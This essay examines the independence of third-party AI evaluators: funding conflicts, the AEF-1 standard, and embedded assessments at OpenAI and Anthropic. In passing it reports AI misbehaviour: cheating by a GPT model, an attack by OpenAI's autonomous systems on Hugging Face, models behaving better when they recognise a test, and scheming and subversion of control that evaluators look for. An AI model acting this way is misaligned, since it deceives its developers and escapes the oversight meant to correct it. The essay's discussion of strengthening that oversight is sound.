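Legal protection would help evaluators whose work might break a company's rules. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that many speakers at a workshop wanted legal and technical "safe harbors". The legal kind would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits, and the technical kind would keep the company from suspending their accounts. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, a group that works on security law, argued that laws on software security research need to explicitly cover tests for problems such as bias and harmful outputs.

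It is hard to decide who counts as a good-faith tester, since someone planning an attack could claim to be one. Companies could require testers to register, but they would then know whose accounts to treat differently. Protecting anyone who follows published rules and reports the findings would let testers stay anonymous, but they would be less certain beforehand that the protection covered them.

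Developers could also agree on how to run public benchmarks. Evaluators don't use the same number of tasks. Of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used 477 for o3 and o4-mini, CAISI uses 489 and Epoch AI uses 484. A shared method would remove these needless differences, but it would also let the companies set the conditions of their own tests. They should therefore publish results from a neutral harness alongside those from their preferred one.

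Developers' private tests, which nobody else can run, need a different remedy. Astra's hallucination rate, roughly how often it makes things up, was 4.2% on OpenAI's internal test and 51% on Artificial Analysis's own test. The two tests may define the rate differently, but readers can't easily find out. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, complained that OpenAI's technical document didn't even give the number of questions.

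A third party could hold private tests and run them on every company's models. Artificial Analysis already does this with 657 private tasks from a benchmark by the software company Zapier. If an AI developer supplied the test, that developer would still know the questions, so its own model's score would need a warning. Running the test on rivals' models would also send the questions to the rivals' servers.

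### What customers can't see

Outsiders can test only what developers sell or give away. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, so ordinary testers could not evaluate it. ARC Prize could read the notes that Astra carried from one move to the next, but not the private reasoning that OpenAI's settings preserved. Customers also cannot inspect the training data to find out whether a developer prepared its model for a particular test.

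Safeguards make dangerous abilities especially hard to measure. Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI, a company that tests models. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% when the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and at 56% when refusals counted as failures. Both scores are useful to a customer, but neither measures Fable 5's underlying ability. CAISI largely avoided this problem when it compared GLM-5.2 with American models, because it had versions of the American models with the system-level safeguards switched off. The public can't get those versions, so CAISI's work on the American models was not independent of their developers.

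With a bought account, an outside evaluator can measure how well a product works as sold, with its filters on and at its normal price, which is what someone choosing between products needs to know. But this testing comes too late to help decide whether a model is safe to release, because by the time an outside evaluator can buy access, everyone else can too. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models did, but its report is dated 22 days after the model's release. By then anyone could have downloaded the weights, and Z.ai could not take them back.

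## Does it matter who pays the evaluator?

Testing a model before its release takes specialist staff and a lot of computing. Customers won't pay for tests of a model they can't yet buy, so the money has to come from donors, governments or AI companies. Medicine has a similar problem, because drug companies pay for many trials of their own products. Researchers have measured how the results of those trials differ from those of other trials.

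### Evidence from medicine

Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, published the review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. The review covers 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Most of its findings are risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 studies with other sponsors favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 manufacturer-sponsored studies would.

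| Finding | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | Not given |

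The reviewers found no difference between sponsored studies and others in how researchers had assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The flaws that the usual quality checks detect therefore could not explain the favourable results.

A sponsor can influence a study before those checks apply. University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) quotes the review's senior author, Lisa Bero, who points to how the question is framed and how the study is designed. A company could, for example, compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's and still run the trial correctly. The AI equivalent would be a carefully scored test on tasks that suit the sponsor's model. The weaker agreement between results and conclusions is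 also a reason to read an evaluation's scores as well as its summary.

Bero called the evidence "definitive", but the reviewers rated its certainty as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Companies may also prefer to sponsor trials of drugs that already look promising, which would produce some favourable results without any bias.

We can't assume the effect is the same size in AI. A drug company often runs the trial itself, while many AI evaluators choose their own methods, and an outsider can repeat a public benchmark in days. These differences should reduce bias in AI evaluations. But a drug company must satisfy a regulator before selling a new drug, and most AI evaluations face no such check. To measure the effect in AI, researchers would need to compare paid and unpaid evaluations of the same models.

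The amount of money matters as well as its source, because a small token budget can hide a dangerous ability from an honest evaluator.

### How AI evaluators get their money

METR depends on donations and takes no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of the companies that build the most advanced models. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and UK AISI, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. But it accepts free model access and many free tokens from developers, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer therefore can't stop METR from paying its staff, but could make its work more expensive by ending this support.

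SecureBio asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and takes no funding for others. It states which applies in its public reports. It doesn't accept money that depends on the results, and it gives developers no control over its research.

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them, accepts donations that METR would refuse. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that 6% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. No developer paid it directly, and the donors attached no restrictions. As of November 2026, Transluce had not done any paid evaluations, but its policy allows them if both it and the developer disclose the payment.

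Transluce would therefore lose more than a third of its income if employees of those two companies stopped giving. How worrying this is depends partly on the number of donors, which the policy doesn't give. One person who supplies 30% of the budget has much more influence than thirty people who each supply 1%. The policy counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for the developer when they gave the money. A donation from someone who had left Anthropic a month earlier with valuable shares would not count toward the 32%.

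Even so, Transluce gives readers figures they can use to judge its work. It promises to disclose funding from a developer's immediate competitors, and the organisation itself holds no shares in AI developers. Staff can't evaluate a developer's systems if they work for that developer, or if they, their spouses or their dependants have a significant financial interest in it.

### Companies that sell to the developers they rank

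Some evaluators, such as Arena and the data company Scale AI, have developers as customers. Such an evaluator might judge a good customer's models leniently. A data company could also favour its customers' models without meaning to. Its annotators may write example answers for training and then judge models' answers in tests, where they would tend to reward the style they had taught.

Researchers have simulated this with two imaginary data companies, one using GPT-4o as its annotators and the other using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two models had almost the same Chatbot Arena rating at the time. Each wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new model on each set. The new models then answered 805 questions from a separate test, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both judged the results. The training data contained no inside information about the test.

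| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

The judges differed by 11.6 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. On a rating scale like Arena's, the model trained on Claude's answers was 7 points behind when GPT-4o judged and 81 points ahead when Claude did.

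The experiment can't show which judge was biased. If the two trained models were equally good, nearly all the bias was Claude's. But if an impartial judge would have preferred the model trained on Claude's answers about 55% of the time, each judge favoured the model trained on its own answers by about 6 percentage points. A real company employs many annotators with different tastes, which would probably weaken the effect. It should be weaker still on questions with one correct answer.

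Holding out the test questions doesn't solve this problem. Banks have to keep some divisions apart to prevent conflicts of interest, and a data company could do the same with its training and testing businesses. That would protect the questions but wouldn't help much if both divisions hired the same annotators. It would be better to use judges from several companies, as Artificial Analysis does with the AI judges in its office-work test.

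### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as the first organisation to embed evaluators at Anthropic. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work.

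Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company is paying because the pooled or government funding it would prefer doesn't exist yet.

Accenture also has a large business built around Anthropic's products. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) describes a December 2025 deal under which Accenture would train 30,000 consultants to promote the use of Claude. According to Anthropic, the partners planned to offer Claude to banks, medical researchers and public services. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code.

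This business may create a bigger conflict than the evaluation fee. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, the firm's consultants would have to explain it to clients they had advised to use Claude. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the Anthropic deal, so it also has a commercial interest in one of Anthropic's main competitors.

There is a case for choosing Accenture anyway. It knows how businesses use AI, and it is large enough to survive losing one evaluation contract, which a small non-profit might not be. Its work with OpenAI makes it less dependent on Anthropic. It would also damage its reputation if it overlooked a fault that later harmed its clients.

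On the day of Anthropic's announcement, AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation groups, published an open letter with stricter conditions. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the company they examine, a condition Accenture doesn't meet. The signatories also want funding arrangements that give evaluators confidence they will still have money after unflattering findings.

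A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the company's own criteria, under which evaluators should not own shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might be large enough to meet them, depending on how much of its consulting business relies on Claude. In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, which accepts no payment from AI companies. If both organisations examine the same questions and publish their answers, readers can see whether the paid evaluator is consistently more favourable.

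### What the AEF-1 standard requires

The AI Evaluator Forum published the first version of its standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance* page. SecureBio helped develop the standard, and so did METR's staff, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The rules for independent evaluators therefore come largely from evaluators who will be judged by them.

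SecureBio describes how it fulfils the standard under five headings:

1. **Access and resources.** The evaluator needs enough of both to do the work. SecureBio requests versions of a model close to the one that will go on sale, as well as versions without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which ones it received and says so if its access was inadequate.
2. **Conflicts of interest.** The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator (section 2.2 of the standard). The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy (section 2.3) and disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation (section 2.4).
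3. **Analytic autonomy.** The evaluator chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the text of its own report. SecureBio lets the developer read the report before publication to identify confidential business information.
4. **Transparent methods and results.** The report covers the tests, the harness, the settings, the scores and the period of access, in enough detail for readers to interpret the results.
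5. **Sensitive information.** The evaluator may withhold dangerous details and protected intellectual property. The developer has no right to remove a result because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

Evaluators also complete a checklist that readers can consult. METR used the standard for a May 2026 report on risks from leading AI models, and Transluce used it for an evaluation of how models behave in conversations about mental health.

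AEF-1 allows a developer to pay for its own evaluation, as SecureBio's practice shows. SecureBio bans payment that depends on the results, so it can't receive a bonus for a good report, but the developer can still decline to hire it again after a bad one. To comply with AEF-1, Accenture would have to disclose its other business with Anthropic, whereas the Forum's letter would exclude Accenture.

### Objections to AEF-1

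In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, published in November 2026, Bak-Coleman argued that the Forum's twelve members are too closely tied to the AI industry to count as independent. He writes that wealthy people invest in AI companies and give money to charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He applies a test from METR's own conflict policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. As a comparison, he imagines the same ties between oil companies, charities and environmental inspectors.

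These ties don't show that any particular finding was wrong. An evaluator eager to please OpenAI is unlikely to have published METR's findings about cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. Publishing them doesn't prove that METR is impartial, though, because donors worried about AI may welcome alarming results. Bak-Coleman's concern is also partly about public trust, and people may reasonably distrust an arrangement even if no one has found a false result.

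In December, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the text of AEF-1 in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He identifies several gaps and objects that AEF-1 ignores most of the existing research on conflicts of interest.

#### Past employment

The AEF-1 checklist covers people who work for the developer or a direct competitor while working on the evaluation. It has no look-back period, so an evaluator who left the developer last month can truthfully answer "no". The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

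Bak-Coleman gives two examples. A former OpenAI employee at METR contributed to its May 2026 report, which covered OpenAI, and the checklist did not mention the earlier job. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion is listed as a contributor to GPT-4o's system card. That researcher later co-wrote Transluce's evaluation of how GPT-4o and other models behave in mental-health conversations. The second case seems more serious, because the researcher had helped document one of the models being tested.

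Defenders of the standard can answer that many people who know how to test advanced models learned at AI companies. Former employees may also know which records to ask for. This is a good argument against a four-year ban, but not against disclosure, which would take a line or two per person. Section 2.4 arguably requires disclosure already, since a recent job with the developer is a potential conflict of interest. A specific question in the checklist would make it harder to overlook.

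#### Job offers

An evaluator who hopes to join the developer has a reason to please it now, so a pending offer is potentially worse than a past job. One member of the team for METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there. The checklist question about simultaneous employment was still correctly answered "No".

Bak-Coleman got this from the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR told readers more than the checklist required. But disclosure doesn't help readers much here, because they can't tell how the talks affected the person's judgement. A better rule would require evaluators to tell their employer when talks begin and stop working on that company until the talks end or a set period has passed. Small organisations would sometimes lose an expert in the middle of a project, but they could reduce the disruption by having someone without a conflict check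 the expert's earlier work.

#### Competitors' stakes

Section 2.2 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. In principle, OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. Section 2.4 would require the evaluator to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it.

Goodfire, an AI research company, is an example of an evaluator whose funding could matter. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A minority investor often has little say in a company's daily work, and banning all such investments could exclude many start-ups with useful skills.

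Still, extending section 2.2 to direct competitors would be simple, and control by a rival is hard to justify. A rival may gain from an unfair report, and an embedded evaluator sees confidential information the rival would want. Medical guidelines offer a milder rule for smaller stakes. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count ties to makers of competing products as relevant. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

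#### Relatives and colleagues

Bak-Coleman also criticises the standard's treatment of family, friends and colleagues. He gives the invented example of a company founder who hands his shares to his sister and then sets up an organisation to evaluate the company. No specific question in the checklist would reveal this.

Rules like Transluce's cover only spouses and dependants, presumably because they share a household's money. Any such rule will leave someone out, and requiring people to list every friend in the industry would be unworkable. METR's reasonable-outsider test is more useful for these cases than a longer list of relatives, because nobody needs a specific question about sisters to see the problem with that founder.

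#### Donors' holdings

An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still depend on donors who own shares in them. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose those stakes. Even METR's strict rule on donations from AI company employees wouldn't necessarily cover an investor or a former executive. METR also receives money from pooled funds, and an AI company employee could have donated to one without directing any of the money to METR.

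Donors usually have less power over an evaluator than clients do. They don't choose the model, the test or the date of the report, and Transluce refuses any funding that would give a donor editorial control. Many donors also support this work because they fear that AI is dangerous, so their opinions may conflict with their financial interests. An evaluator can't easily find out what every donor owns.

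An evaluator can ask its largest donors, though. A rule covering anyone who supplies more than, say, 5% of its income would involve only a handful of people and capture most of the possible influence. The evaluator could publish the answers in broad bands to protect donors' privacy.

#### The hope of future access

The last gap is the hardest to close because a standard for a single evaluation can't remove the pressure to please a developer that controls future access. This pressure doesn't depend on payment, so it affects METR as much as Accenture.

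As a partial remedy, Adan and colleagues suggest in their work on joint testing that access terms cover several years and state the duration and renewal conditions in writing. They checked Kenya's part in an international test of AI agents against this condition and found neither the duration nor the renewal terms in the public record.

A longer agreement postpones the pressure but doesn't remove it, since the evaluator will start to think about renewal as the end approaches. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends rotating evaluators so that they don't become too friendly with the developer's staff. A fixed term of several years that can't be renewed immediately could combine the two ideas. The evaluator would have little to gain from pleasing the developer in the final year. But the developer would lose someone who had learned how its systems worked, and rotation would require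 enough qualified evaluators to take turns.

The medical evidence suggests that disclosure alone is not enough, though defenders of AEF-1 can fairly say that it sets only minimum conditions. Cochrane's reviewers could compare sponsored studies with others only because they knew who had paid for them, and the sponsored studies still produced more favourable results. Recusal and changing who controls the money can reduce the bias that disclosure helps outsiders detect.

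### Pooled funds and assigned evaluators

A developer can influence an evaluation by choosing a friendly evaluator, cutting its funding or ending its work. The table shows how far different arrangements prevent this when an evaluator needs confidential access. The last two arrangements are proposals.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator? | Can the developer cut its money? | Can the developer end its work? |
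|---|---|---|---|
| METR's donations | The developer decides whom to admit | No, only its free tokens | Yes, by ending access |
| Transluce's donations | The developer decides whom to admit | Not directly, but employees could stop giving | Yes, by ending access |
| SecureBio's paid assessments | The developer, if SecureBio agrees | Yes, for future work | Yes, by ending access |
| Anthropic's agreement with Accenture | The developer | Yes, within the terms of the contract | Yes, within the terms of the contract |
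| Pooled industry fund | Depends on the fund's rules | Not alone, but it can stop contributing | Yes, unless access is guaranteed |
| Clearinghouse with voluntary fees | The clearinghouse | It can leave the scheme | It can leave the scheme |

Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an AI Assessment Fund that all the leading companies would pay into. Philanthropy has funded these assessments so far, but it is unpredictable and too small for the growing demand. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together the fund's first members and provide the initial money.

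The companies could probably afford it. Anthropic's planned investment of $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, enough to cover the computing for more than 500 tests as expensive as ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra. Staff and secure facilities would use up much of that, but lack of money is not the main obstacle.

A pooled fund makes it harder for one company to punish one evaluator. But a fund run by the companies could make the problem worse. An evaluator with several separate clients can risk annoying one of them, while an evaluator that loses the fund's support loses all its industry money at once. The fund would need trustees who don't work for the contributors, and it would need to give multi-year grants. Companies would also have to commit their money in advance, since otherwise each could threaten to leave after a bad report.

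A clearinghouse would go further by taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose that the US government create a body to accredit evaluators, finance them through industry fees and assign them to audits. They compare this to the auditing of public companies, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the auditors.

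They exaggerate when they write that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies select. Government institutes such as CAISI also test models, and outsiders can evaluate any model on sale. But developers do choose most of the outsiders who get access to a model before its release, and neutral assignment would change that. An evaluator whose next job came from the clearinghouse would have little financial reason to favor the developer it was testing.

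The main weakness is that the fees would be voluntary. A developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could leave and hire a different one, so membership would have to bring some advantage, such as easier access to government contracts. A clearinghouse would also need enough accredited evaluators to choose from. In a specialised field such as biological weapons, only a few groups may be qualified, and some of them will have worked for the developer before.

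Government involvement also creates a risk of political interference. Garcia and Siegel Singh want private evaluators under federal oversight partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more political influence. The same influence could reach the clearinghouse, which might withdraw accreditation from evaluators whose findings embarrassed the administration. Such interference would be easier to detect if the clearinghouse's leaders served fixed terms and it published its reasons for every assignment.

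The EU could set rules for independence without choosing evaluators itself. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications of outside evaluators who assess models with systemic risk under the EU's code of practice. The Commission has since published a report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Official requirements could include the look-back periods and limits on competitors' control that Bak-Coleman finds missing from AEF-1. They would also apply to evaluators who had not volunteered to follow a standard. However, a developer free to pick any qualified evaluator could still pick the most lenient one.

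## Can an evaluator work inside a developer and stay independent?

An evaluator who takes no money from a developer still needs its permission to see confidential material. In 2026 some developers began to allow much more access, bringing outside evaluators into their offices and giving them access to unreleased models, training records and staff. These embedded evaluators can examine things they couldn't see through a paid account, but the developer decides whom to admit, what to show them and how much of it they may publish.

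### Why evaluators moved inside

For several years, outside evaluators mostly tested nearly finished models shortly before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three weaknesses in this approach. A developer's staff often use a model long before the public does, so a misaligned model could do harm inside the company, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and evaluators can't test those by asking the model questions. And a model that recognises a pre-release test may behave better during it than in normal use.

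Apollo gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

The attack alarmed the industry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on companies to pace the development of the most advanced AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also posted in support of embedding evaluators.

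Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. An embedded evaluator can look at this material and give the public a reasoned conclusion. That would be better than relying on the company's word, provided the evaluator sees enough and can say what it found. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

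### The open letter's five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September, six days after Altman's promise. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories run organisations that would like to do this work, among them Transluce's chief executive, so they have an interest in generous access. The letter sets five minimum conditions:

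1. Independence: the evaluator controls its own report, and discloses and reduces its conflicts of interest. The developer does not own or govern it, gives it no other significant business and never makes payment depend on the findings.
2. Variety: the developer admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Transparency: the evaluator publishes its methods, findings, access and terms. The developer can redact only to protect critical interests, such as security or intellectual property, and only through a time-limited process. The evaluator can speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter.
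4. Protection from retaliation: the evaluator has reasonable protection from lawsuits and can count on its funding after an unflattering report.
5. Access: the evaluator gets the same systems, data, tools and rooms as senior employees who assess similar risks, and can talk to relevant staff candidly and one to one. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

OpenAI published its own principles four days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that they include time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers often allow this because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. A delay makes less sense when the finding is that a company misjudged a risk in the past, since the company can't fix that.

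### Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms.

From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks, including Christmas, with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can also run some of their own tests. This is more access than outside testers usually get.

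Transluce can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This may be the most valuable term in the agreement, because OpenAI can't quietly steer the work away from a subject if its refusals will be published. But the term protects only against refusals, and an evaluator who sees only a selection of OpenAI's tests may not know what else to ask for.

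OpenAI pays Transluce no fee, but it pays for computing and provides devices and temporary desks. It therefore can't withhold a fee after a bad report, although the computing it supplies limits how much Transluce can test.

OpenAI must also approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is unavoidable when people will handle a company's secrets. But OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a persistent critic, and Transluce's promise to report refusals of access doesn't extend to rejected staff.

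Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so the category of non-public information has no obvious limit. If the redactions meaningfully affect the conclusions, Transluce can say so.

The other restriction is stricter. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose it found that OpenAI's tests missed 2% of the deception by a released model and 20% by an internal one. The public would see only the 2% figure, even though the internal result would better indicate what to expect from future releases.

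The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee, normally after raising them with its contact at OpenAI. The committee would see both figures in that example, but outsiders could not tell what it did about them.

The table compares Transluce's terms with the letter.

| Condition | Met? | Main reason |
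|---|---|---|
| Independence | Mostly | Transluce controls its report and takes no fee, but OpenAI approves its staff |
| Variety | Partly | OpenAI admitted four organisations, all to work on alignment, safeguards or monitoring |
| Transparency | Partly | The terms are public, but OpenAI can withhold more than the letter allows |
| Protection from retaliation | Barely | OpenAI has no fee to withdraw, but the published terms offer no protection from lawsuits or guarantee of later access |
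| Access | No | Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's |

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its report on the pilot while it negotiates for the fuller assessment.

### Apollo, METR and Goodfire

Apollo Research has more time than Transluce. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), to investigate whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims Apollo will check: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that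 the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Starting from specific claims makes the work easier to judge. If Apollo can't examine a claim properly, it will say so in its report, whereas the gap might go unmentioned in a general review. Apollo will publish two reports, each listing the questions it could not assess.

Apollo's terms are close to the letter on transparency in one respect, because OpenAI can't redact a finding simply for being unfavourable. OpenAI can still redact the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can then explain how much the redaction matters.

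The rules on conversations with staff fall further short. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned a safety test that the company ran and then dropped, Apollo would need a record of the test or a statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI declined to give one, Apollo could report that and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule guards against publishing a misunderstanding from a casual conversation, but when no record exists, it lets the company decide whether an employee's account of it can be published.

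Apollo and OpenAI have also jointly tested training meant to prevent scheming, Apollo's term for models covertly working against their developers. Apollo will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages something similar. Financial auditors try to avoid reviewing work they helped with, because they may be slow to find fault with it. The letter's ban on other significant business doesn't clearly cover joint research, though readers have as much reason to know about joint research as about other business.

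METR plans to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed access. METR had already found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. It reported in October that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. Outsiders who bought access to a finished product could not have discovered this. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

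Goodfire, by contrast, will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator has an obvious conflict of interest if the company it evaluates might buy it, though Goodfire's refusal suggests that it values its independence. OpenAI could avoid the problem by calling Goodfire a research partner and reserving "assessor" for the other three.

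### How close is this to an employee's access?

Critics compared the November terms with what Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations really seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

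Von Arx argues that in conversation, staff tell evaluators about things the evaluators have overlooked. An evaluator can request a document only after learning that it exists, and the person most likely to mention it may not be on an approved list. Requiring the company's involvement also discourages anyone who wants to raise a concern without managers knowing.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can get formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their relevance to important safety claims.

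Some limits on access are reasonable, because internal messages contain personal matters and trade secrets unrelated to safety, and few employees can see everything themselves. These concerns would justify excluding particular channels, or letting evaluators search only for messages relevant to their task, but not withholding the messages altogether. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary pilots but concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presents them as meeting a later, weaker commitment under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises that AI companies made at the end of September.

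Part of the trouble is that "employee-like" has no agreed meaning. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed more precise terms for tests of dangerous capabilities. They separate access to the model, information about it and time for testing, then define three overall levels. At AL1, evaluators get black-box access and minimal information. At AL2, they get grey-box access (a partial view of the model's workings) and substantial information. At AL3, they get white-box access and comprehensive information.

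Transluce's pilot seems closest to AL2, since it includes raw reasoning and internal documents, but only a selection of them. The levels fit some embedded work less well. METR's recent study of Anthropic used very detailed internal information, but METR had no access to the unreleased models the study covered. A single label would not show that difference, so evaluators should describe each kind of access separately.

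### What METR found at Anthropic

METR investigated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Models that help build better models could accelerate progress, and outsiders who see only released products might notice late. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Towards the end, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

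Anthropic gave METR a wide range of information. METR's list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes training measurements, the compute used for training, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team judged that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported this as "around twice as quickly", which leaves out the team's considerable uncertainty. The team would not have been surprised if the rate had been 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

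Some of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. After October 2025 the scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

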